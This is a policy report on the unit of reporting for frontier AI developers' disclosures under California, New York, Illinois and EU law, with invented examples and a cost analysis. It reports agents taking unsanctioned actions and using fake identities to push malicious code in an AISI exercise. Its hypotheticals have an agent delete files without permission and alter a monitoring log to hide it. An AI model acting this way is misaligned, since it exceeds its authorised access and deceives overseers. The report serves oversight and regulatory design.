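# Choosing the unit of reporting for frontier AI developers' disclosures to regulators

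## What a reporting rule has to specify

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require these companies to report on what their models can do, what harm the models could cause and what the companies do to prevent it. Each requirement needs a unit of reporting, which is the thing that one entry describes. An entry might describe a model, a training run, a product in use, a team or the whole company. The unit determines which patterns a regulator can see and how much work the developer has to do, because a company that keeps its records by product may have to rebuild them to report by model.

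Suppose a regulator asks how often a developer's AI agents act without authorization. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) For example, in a case from July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

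Across the exercise, 8% of runs contained an unsanctioned action. The share was 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs, by subtraction), 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the other five models. Counting events instead of runs could give either 19 actions or a few connected incidents from the same log. AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents, because most of them came from one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, for which it created several fake identities.

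AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. A count by model would combine these actions with anything the public versions did behind working filters, while a count by deployment would separate them. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how these models behave elsewhere.

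Which count is most useful depends on what the regulator wants it for. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early case for reporting, gives three purposes: making governments, developers and outside experts aware of risks, pushing developers toward safer practices, and giving policymakers enough information to respond to new dangers. Its list of reportable information combines upcoming training runs, the domains where a model is in use, individual safety incidents and the developer's organizational risk management. A legal rule must also specify which of these gets its own entry.

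### Five separate choices

A reporting rule has to specify whom it covers, what one entry describes, what data the entry contains, when the report is due and who receives it. People debating "model-based" and "company-based" regulation often treat several of these choices as one, although a rule can use a different unit for each.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats coverage as the task of deciding which entities must comply with which obligations, and describes thresholds as the standard tool. It gives the example of the US Fair Labor Standards Act, under which a business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below the enterprise threshold and is exempt from the recordkeeping duties. The threshold does not determine what a larger business's records must describe.

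The same gap exists in AI law. A coverage trigger, the test that decides which developers or models a rule applies to, is often based on training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model, usually measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* summarises California's SB 53 as covering companies that develop models with more than 10^26 FLOPs. The law requires the largest of these companies to summarise each quarter how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models. A single model can therefore bring a whole company under the law, but the summary concerns what the company does with its models in-house.

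The opposite pairing, a company-level trigger with model-level reporting, is also possible. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a trigger based on the company, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the duties themselves should often concern a developer's procedures and activities, but they treat this as a further claim and leave room for some requirements about model properties. A reader could therefore accept their trigger and still want one entry per model.

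Once coverage is settled, an entry can still take very different forms, as existing documents show. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes that model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The evaluation organization METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses risk from AI agents inside these companies. METR designed the exercise around the company and a repeating schedule instead of a model and its release. Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) also work at the company level, and extend to a company's suppliers and customers.

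Some measures make sense only for certain reporting units. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI systems have taken over AI research and the consequences. Performance on a test of research skill describes a single model, while researcher headcount describes a team, and the paper recommends splitting headcount by team (pre-training, trust and safety, and so on). Compute as a share of all research spending makes most sense for a company. A rule that required headcount in an entry about one model would force the developer to divide up people who work on several models, and the resulting number would mean little.

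Chan and colleagues propose a record for each case of an AI system subverting research work, with a description of the action, the date, the context, the method of detection, the severity and an assessment of the cause. Their examples of context are the task, the model and the level of autonomy. A regulator could use these fields to total the incidents by model, but would need the rule to add a field for the team to total them by team.

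The timing of a report is easy to confuse with its unit because a system card sets both, covering one model and coming out on its release date. But developers use models internally before releasing them, for weeks or months according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a report due at the announcement would have come after all of that use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring a report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. It notes that a fixed schedule is simpler to enforce, while a trigger based on change could be more informative but relies on the developer to notice the change. Either approach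 could be used whether the unit is a model, a deployment or a team.

Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive details of development and deployment, while information about risks and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to other developers that submit their own reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest a high-level public report, with the sensitive detail going to regulators and trusted third parties. The choice of recipient can limit how fine-grained the unit of reporting can be. For example, an entry that links an internal model to its model family helps a regulator infer what safety training the model has had, but publishing it too early could reveal a new pretraining run to competitors well before release.

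### How a developer's work divides up

The units overlap because a developer's models and products do not correspond one to one. Development starts with a training run, one continuous process of adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In the first and usually largest run, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large share of the internet. The result is a base model. Later runs, together called post-training, change its behaviour. Many use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

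Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining once took roughly 99% of a model's training compute, but that by mid-2025 observers put post-training at 10 to 20% and expected its share to grow. They also show how hard it is to decide which compute belongs to a training run. When a run fails and restarts from an earlier saved state, the repeated work might or might not count twice. It is also unclear whether to count compute spent on techniques that gain nothing or on generating artificial training data. A rule can settle these points, but it must do so explicitly, or two developers that do identical work will report different totals.

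Developers train a base model further to produce model versions, each a particular set of weights. Several versions can share a base, and developers sell related models of different sizes as a family. Some of the small ones are distilled, meaning the developer trained them to imitate a larger model. In everyday use, "model" can mean the base, one version or the family. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises another problem, which may grow as researchers work on continual learning, in which the weights keep changing during use. A developer with such a system would have no obvious point at which one version stops and the next begins.

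A deployment is a model version put to use with particular safeguards, tools, permissions and users, inside or outside the company. One version can be in many deployments. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, so the entry for a deployment of such a system needs to name more than one model.

Teams, meaning groups of staff with a common task and manager, do not correspond to individual models. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A team may do one of these jobs for every model the company trains, and many teams work on each model. Teams also merge and split, often with no change to any model.

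The next level up is the legal entity, which can sign contracts, own assets and answer in court. One business may consist of several legal entities, and it may train a model in one and sell it through another. In this report, "company" means the whole business, including its affiliates. SB 53 also counts affiliates when measuring a developer's revenue.

### An invented company

To illustrate the mismatch, this section uses an invented frontier developer, Larkfield, with invented figures. Larkfield's base model took 8×10^25 FLOP to pretrain. A later reinforcement learning run of 4×10^25 FLOP turned it into an agent version that can carry out long tasks with tools. Larkfield offers this version to the public as a chat service and as an agent. It also runs an internal copy without the public safeguards, and a research team and an infrastructure team use agents built on that copy.

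| Unit | Entries for Larkfield (all figures invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Training run | Two: pretraining (8×10^25 FLOP) and reinforcement learning (4×10^25 FLOP) |
| Base model | One |
| Model version | One: the agent version, including its internal copy |
| Deployment | Three: public chat, public agent, internal agents |
| Team using the internal agents | Two: research and infrastructure |
| Company | One |

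A report organized by model has no separate row for the internal copy, because its weights are the same as the public version's. The two differ only in their safeguards, permissions and users, and a report organized by deployment would show those differences.

Whether a developer is covered also depends on whether the rule counts compute by run or by model. Neither of Larkfield's runs reaches 10^26 FLOP, but the agent version's total is 1.2×10^26 FLOP if both runs count. *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, says California includes later fine-tuning and material modification in a model's compute, so both runs would count there. If the threshold applied to each run separately, Larkfield could do the same work and fall outside the law.

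Even the term "internally deployed model" may or may not cover Larkfield's agents, depending on how it is defined. Charnock and colleagues apply it to any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if outsiders can also use the model. Larkfield's agent version easily meets that definition. Charnock and colleagues note that earlier papers reserved the idea for systems available only to the developer. Under that narrower definition, Larkfield could argue that the public already has access to the model, and a regulator would have to reply that the copy without safeguards is a separate system.

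Suppose the regulator asks about unauthorized actions, and the developer has one to report. The research team gave an internal agent a task, and the agent deleted files on the infrastructure team's server without permission from either team. A report by model would combine the deletion with everything that version of the agent did in public. If the rule asks for a rate, the total would include every public user's tasks, and a handful of internal events could become too small a fraction to notice. A report by deployment would count the deletion under internal agents, and a report by company would add it to one overall total. For reports by team, the rule must also specify whether the event belongs to the team that set the task or the team that lost the files. Otherwise, both teams might report the deletion, or each might leave it to the other.

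## Units used in current AI laws

The first US reporting duties for frontier AI concerned training runs and computing clusters. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, the largest models. The main threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute. These companies had to describe their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster separately had to report its location and total computing power.

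In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made this a quarterly notification. A company would have listed each training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months, and each cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to complete 10^26 operations. The government could therefore have used the cluster reports to see where a run of that size was possible before anyone started one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau did not finalise the rule.

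State legislators in California, New York and Illinois kept the figure of 10^26 but used it to help determine which companies their laws cover. None of the three laws requires an entry on each training run.

### Who the laws cover

SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model above the 10^26 threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to, so a company can fall under the law before its model exists. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

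The New York State Senate's final text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes the same revenue threshold and a similar territorial limit in Illinois.

The EU's AI Act uses the model as its unit. It places duties on the "provider", the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market, with stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Its most relevant part here is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Companies do not have to follow the Code,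 and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and a company that does so could organize its risk reporting differently from the signatories.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine whom the law covers. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. SB 53 does not require a similar review of what each report describes.

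### Documents about the whole company

All four regimes require a document that explains how the company manages severe risks. In California this is the frontier AI framework, which a large developer must publish on its website and follow. It covers ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risk from using its models internally. One framework covers all the developer's frontier models. The developer must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

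New York's and California's frameworks cover the same topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. However, New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California asks how they approach it. Under the EU Code, each provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, reassesses it at least every 12 months and gives the full text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

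Illinois adds a yearly independent audit of large developers, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes as the first requirement of its kind. According to FMG Law, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with its own framework. The audited unit is therefore the company, which also writes the standard it is audited against. If the company commits in its framework to testing every model version, the auditor can look for those tests, but if its commitments are only general, the state could learn very little about any particular model from a clean audit.

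California and New York both considered requiring audits and dropped them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted reporting duties do not include audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill, as introduced, would have required large developers to retain outside auditors.

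New York instead requires registration. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if any of this information materially changes or if ownership of a frontier model passes to someone else. Selling one model can therefore require a new filing about the company, but the statute does not require a list of the company's models. The supervising office could ask for one, because it decides the form and can require further information.

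That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September 2026. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. They share the cost of running the regime, and a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act a week after the portal opened.

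The EU registers models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will, and the Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk. New York's DIGIT must publish a list of companies. The European list could be a starting point for counting a company's frontier models, while the New York list would at most confirm that the company has filed.

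### Reports about a model

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a transparency report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version. This applies to every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold for large developers. The report must state the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A developer can meet the requirement with a system card that contains all this information.

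The transparency report is due by the time the developer deploys the model. Both statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation. A model that stays inside the company therefore needs no report, however widely the staff use it. The invented developer Larkfield would publish one report for its agent version. That report could list the public chat service and public agent as intended uses, but the rules on its contents would not require Larkfield to describe the internal copy that runs without the public safeguards.

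The unit could also affect penalties. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and failure to publish a required document is a violation. The statute does not specify how to count violations, but on one plausible reading each missing document counts separately. A company that released three models without reports would then have committed three violations, while a company with no framework for the same three models would have committed one.

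In Europe, under the Code, a provider prepares a Safety and Security Model Report containing a model's risk assessment and safeguards. The provider should submit it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, but a provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. For its most capable models, the provider generally updates the report at least every six months. A provider may also cover several models in one report when the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. This would suit a family of related models, but a reader comparing two companies could find that one reports by model and the other by family.

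Providers also keep technical documentation on each general-purpose model, whether or not it has systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, providers share part of this information with companies that want to build the model into their own products. This helps those companies comply with the law, but they do not automatically receive the Model Report.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. The duties it enforces began to apply to new models a year earlier. Under the AI Act, information requests go to the provider of the model concerned, so the Commission can ask for details that the standard report leaves out, such as how an internal copy differs from the public one, provided it needs them to assess compliance.

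### Summaries of internal use

California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are the hardest duty to assign to a unit of reporting. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, requires a summary of "any assessment" of this risk. Large developers send these summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing.

On a plain reading, the unit is the assessment, and the developer chooses what each assessment covers. Larkfield could assess its internal agents as a single system and send one summary. It could also assess the research team's use separately from the infrastructure team's use and send two. Or it could include both in a company-wide assessment, in which a problem with one team's agents might take up a single line. All three appear to fit the statute.

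New York's law has almost the same wording but gives the regulator more control over timing. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer that wants a schedule other than quarterly must request it and get the regulator's agreement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current state guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. Illinois also requires periodic summaries, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

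The EU Code has no separate quarterly report on internal use, but its incident duties apply across the model's entire lifecycle, not just after public release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A sample company framework from METR (2025) shows one way to combine the American and European approaches. Its chapter on model reports includes internal-use risk reports, next to the rules for updating a model report. A developer that adopted this layout could at least show which model report each internal-use report belongs with.

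### Incident reports

SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three are unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

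This leaves out much of what a regulator might want to count. California's legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm, as the Assembly committee recorded during the bill's passage. Fake identities like those in AISI's hacking exercise would not meet the fourth test by themselves, because the agent used them against an outside project rather than against the agent's developer.

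California gives frontier developers of any size 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and reports go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require a warning within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. In New York, this warning does not replace the 72-hour report, as Infobae notes.

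California and New York both use the incident as the unit of reporting, and one incident can involve several models. Both states require the reporting form to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use. The last item is a limited form of deployment-level reporting. Neither statute requires a field for the model or version involved, so the form may identify it only if the developer names it in the description.

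European reports contain more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Code asks for the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the response and a root cause analysis. The initial report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These updates matter for the choice of unit because a developer may need weeks to find out which version or safeguard was responsible. The two American statutes merely allow a developer to file an amended report when it learns more.

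### The duties side by side

In the table, a "large" developer is a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. A "systemic-risk model" is one that the EU either presumes to carry systemic risk or designates as carrying it.

| Duty | Coverage trigger | Unit | Schedule | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California and New York: framework | Large developer | Company | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Public |
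| California and New York: transparency report | Any frontier developer; risk summaries only if large | New or substantially modified model | By release to third parties | Public |
| California: internal-use summary | Large developer | Assessment, with scope chosen by the developer | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York: internal-use summary | Large developer | Assessment, with scope chosen by the developer | Quarterly unless DIGIT agrees otherwise | DIGIT |
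| California: incident report | Any frontier developer | Incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; suitable authority for urgent cases |
| New York: incident report | Any frontier developer | Incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | DIGIT; suitable authority for urgent cases |
| New York: disclosure statement | Large developer | Company | Every two years, or on a relevant change | DIGIT, with a public list of filers |
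| Illinois: audit | Large developer | Company's compliance with its framework | Yearly | Results subject to publication rules |
| Illinois: incident report | Any frontier developer | Incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; suitable authority for urgent cases |
| EU: notification | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Model | Within two weeks | European Commission |
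| EU Code: framework | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Provider | Reassessment at least every 12 months | AI Office |
| EU Code: Model Report | Systemic-risk model | Model, or several closely linked models | By market release; updates every six months for the most capable | AI Office |
| EU Code: incident report | Systemic-risk model | Incident | 2 to 15 days, then updates | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

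Illinois also requires a framework, reports on new models and a company disclosure statement, on much the same pattern as New York.

Company documents mostly follow a calendar schedule, while model reports are tied to releases. A quarterly summary may therefore cover a period in which a company used two versions of a model internally, only one of which has a public report so far.

### One event under each law

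The file deletion by Larkfield's internal agent can serve as a test case. Assume that Larkfield has more than $500 million in revenue, operates in all three states, sells its agent in the EU, and discovers the deletion on 1 March 2027. These details are invented too.

The deletion alone would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive Larkfield. The same is likely true in Illinois, whose law is closely aligned with the other two. In the EU, the deletion would count as a serious incident only if it caused serious harm to property or met another of the listed tests, and the loss of a few files would not. The state regulators might still learn of it from an internal-use summary, if Larkfield's risk assessment mentioned it. New York's summary for the quarter would be due by 30 April, almost two months after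 the discovery. An Illinois auditor might also find the deletion later, when checking whether Larkfield had followed its framework's incident procedures.

Suppose the agent also altered the monitoring log to hide what it had done, and Larkfield's safety staff conclude on the same day that this deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Larkfield would have to report to New York within 72 hours, by 4 March, and to California by 16 March. The Illinois report would also be due by 4 March if that state's definition matches. The California and New York forms would record that the incident was associated with internal use. Larkfield would not have to state which team set the task, or that the agent ran on the same weights as the public service.

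The EU might still receive no incident report, because deceiving the developer is not by itself one of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Code's five-day deadline would apply if the event amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. Otherwise, the provider could report the deception in an update to the Model Report, which the Code requires when a provider has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. That update would describe the model as a whole, although the problem arose in an internal deployment with its own permissions.

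### Missing links between the reports

Most of these regimes already combine company, model and incident reports, but the reports are hard to connect. An official in California who received Larkfield's incident report might want to find the risk assessment for the same model, then check whether Larkfield had mentioned the danger in its latest internal-use summary. SB 53 does not require a shared identifier across the three documents. If Larkfield calls the system "an internal research agent" in the incident description but uses its product name in the transparency report, the official would have to ask Larkfield whether they are the same model.

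Confidentiality limits who can compare a developer's disclosures. Transparency reports are public, though a developer can redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the full text for five years. The internal-use summaries are confidential, and California limits access to staff with a specific need to know, so outside researchers could not compare all the documents the way those staff could. The state's yearly public report on incidents will not help researchers much, because it must contain only anonymized and aggregated information. The Office of Emergency Services will not be able to break down its totals by model unless it records the model when it receives each incident report.

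EU rules come closest to linking a provider's disclosures to each other. The provider notifies the Commission of a model, submits a report on it and later describes its involvement in any serious incident. But a model name does not distinguish between two deployments of the same model.

New York could close some of the gap without a new statute. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows DIGIT to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements, including information after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could use this power to require the same model identifier in incident reports, internal-use summaries and company registrations. However, this would not link New York's records to other states' records. Larkfield would report its altered log separately to each state, and a researcher who added up the states' published totals could count one incident three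 times.

A federal law might replace the separate state reports. The Trump administration has promoted a single federal law in place of differing state rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. California and New York can each already designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own incident rules, and a developer can then comply with that standard instead. New York would still require a copy of each federal incident report, but California's SB 53 would not. In both states the substitution covers only incident reporting, so the framework, the transparency reports and the duty to assess internal use would stay under state law. If the federal form identified incidents by company and the state documents identified them by model, the records would be even harder to match than they are now.

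## Weighing what a unit reveals against what it costs

Whether a finer reporting unit justifies the extra work depends on what someone would do differently after seeing the data. If a lawmaker tried to avoid choosing a unit by requiring an entry for every model, deployment and team, the developer would have to build records it may not already keep, and officials would have to read them.

Researchers in other fields have studied both the value of information and the work of providing it. "Value of information" analysis estimates how much a decision would improve with better data. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, which applies the method to the Great Barrier Reef, traces it to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer at Harvard in 1961. The US Paperwork Reduction Act makes federal agencies estimate the work their information requests create, and the Congressional Research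 Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024) calls minimizing that work a fundamental purpose of the Act. There is much less research on AI reporting. Charnock and colleagues, for example, do not estimate the staff time that their proposed reports on internal AI use would take.

### A four-step procedure

Someone drafting a rule can combine the two approaches in four steps:

1. Name the decision that the data should inform.
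2. Find the coarsest unit that could change that decision.
3. Check whether the company's records already use that unit.
4. Price the gap between the records and the report.

The decision that a report is meant to inform has to be specific. "Whether to require human approval before Larkfield's agents change its servers" narrows down the useful data, whereas "monitoring AI risk" could justify collecting almost anything. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of information as the expected benefit of knowing more about the unknowns, through a more precise estimate or a lower chance of a wrong decision. If a regulator would act the same way whatever a report contained, the report would be worth nothing for that decision, though it could still help with something else, such as estimating an industry trend.

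Federal agencies face a similar test when they collect information. *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an agency to show that the information it wants has "practical utility", meaning that it is useful in practice and not only in theory, and that the agency can process it in time to use it. The agency must also show that its request is the least burdensome one that would serve its purpose, and that it does not already have access to the same information. State regulators do not have to follow these rules, but could borrow the tests.

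To find the coarsest useful unit, the drafter can start with a company total and ask whether any plausible figure would change the decision. If none would, the drafter can try a split by model or deployment, then finer units until one could change it. Coarser units usually take less work to report, but not always. A company that defines "unauthorized action" differently for each product would have to reconcile the definitions before producing a total, and might find it easier to report each product separately.

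That is why the procedure includes a separate check of the company's records. Under the federal rules, agencies should fit their requests to existing recordkeeping as far as practicable. When estimating the burden of a request, an agency can leave out records that companies keep in the normal course of business, if it can show that keeping them is usual. It can also leave out work that a state would require anyway. A federal agency that adopted California's unit could therefore count only the additional work, if it showed that California would keep its own requirement.

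If the price turns out too high, the drafter can go back and look for a cheaper unit or a narrower question.

### How a team split can change the decision

Suppose a regulator requires human approval for server changes if any Larkfield team's agents take more than 75 unauthorized actions per 100,000 tasks. The table shows two quarters of internal use. This limit and all of Larkfield's figures are invented.

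| Team | Q1 tasks | Q1 unauthorized actions | Q1 rate per 100,000 | Q2 tasks | Q2 unauthorized actions | Q2 rate per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 900,000 | 9 | 1 | 1,400,000 | 14 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 100,000 | 50 | 50 | 50,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 59 | 5.9 | 1,450,000 | 64 | 4.4 |

The rate for Larkfield's research team stayed the same, while the rate for its infrastructure team doubled and passed the limit. A regulator who saw only the combined rate would conclude that Larkfield's agents had become safer.

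The combined rate is an average of the two teams' rates, weighted by their shares of the tasks. In the first quarter the infrastructure team ran 10% of the tasks, so the combined rate was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9. In the second quarter its rate doubled but its share fell to 3.4%, so the combined rate fell. If its share had stayed at 10%, the combined rate would have risen to 10.9.

Both teams use the same internal deployment, so reporting by deployment would not fix this unless the rule treated agents with permission to change servers as a separate deployment. A company total that included the public products would be even less useful. The team is therefore the coarsest unit of reporting that could change this decision.

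The entry also needs the number of tasks. The infrastructure team's agents took 50 unauthorized actions in each quarter, so a report that listed only incidents would show no change. Dropping the task counts to save money would hide the finding that justified the split.

Even the team rate needs interpretation. The infrastructure team might have stopped giving its agents routine work, leaving them only the difficult tasks on which they had always been more likely to overstep. The agents would be no worse than before, but the change in the mix of tasks would have distorted the team's rate, as it did the combined rate. The regulator could settle this by asking Larkfield, which would take less work than requiring every developer to report by type of task.

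### What goes into reconstruction cost

Reconstruction cost, the work of producing data in a unit that the company's records do not use, has five main parts.

Larkfield has to tag each agent task with a team. This is easy if each team runs its agents under its own account, but if all the teams share one, someone has to change the software that starts the agents. Some work also has no single author. Chan and colleagues point out that research outputs will often be partly human-written and partly AI-generated, so companies may need new systems to record which parts are which.

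An agent may do a job that two teams asked for, or one team may pay for computing power that another uses. Larkfield needs a rule for dividing shared work and computing power between teams, and the result will depend on whether it divides them by tasks, hours or computing cost.

A developer may keep task counts in one system, unauthorized actions in a security log, and team assignments in personnel records. Joining these records requires a common identifier, such as a task number that also appears in the security log.

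A regulator may want last year's figures for comparison, but nobody was tagging tasks by team then. Staff would have to infer the team from old accounts and project names, and some logs may no longer exist. The federal rules generally stop agencies from requiring companies to keep most kinds of records for more than three years, so older figures may be impossible to reconstruct.

Someone has to check that the team figures add up to the company total, and should compare a sample of entries with the original logs. Lawyers will probably also want to read the report before it goes out.

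The federal definition of paperwork burden also includes reading the instructions and training staff to respond, and an agency should add both to its estimate.

The next table shows what each option would cost Larkfield at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour. Rebuilding the past year's records accounts for 3,000 of the set-up hours in the last row.

| Report | Set-up hours | Hours per quarter | First-year hours | First-year cost | Hours in each later year |
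| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company total | 0 | 40 | 160 | $32,000 | 160 |
| By deployment | 200 | 120 | 680 | $136,000 | 480 |
| By team | 1,500 | 200 | 2,300 | $460,000 | 800 |
| By team, with the past year rebuilt | 4,500 | 200 | 5,300 | $1,060,000 | 800 |

Set-up makes up about two thirds of the first-year cost of reporting by team. From the second year, the report costs $160,000, as long as the teams stay the same. Charnock and colleagues expect a similar pattern for their own proposal, with most of the cost in building an inventory of internal models and relatively little in each later report. A regulator that changed the unit every two years would make companies pay for set-up again each time.

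Real estimates are less detailed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports on training runs and computing clusters, it estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the work would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, without breaking this down by activity. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. In *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, divided the hours by 15 to get 333 per company and said this "vastly underestimates" the work. It did not offer its own figure. If only five companies had qualified, the same total would have been 1,000 hours each.

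Neither side explained which records it assumed the companies already had, so it is hard to judge who was closer. A pilot would help, and the federal rules tell agencies to consider one. A one-quarter trial at two or three developers would show how much of the work was tagging and how much was checking.

### Comparing the cost with a prevented loss

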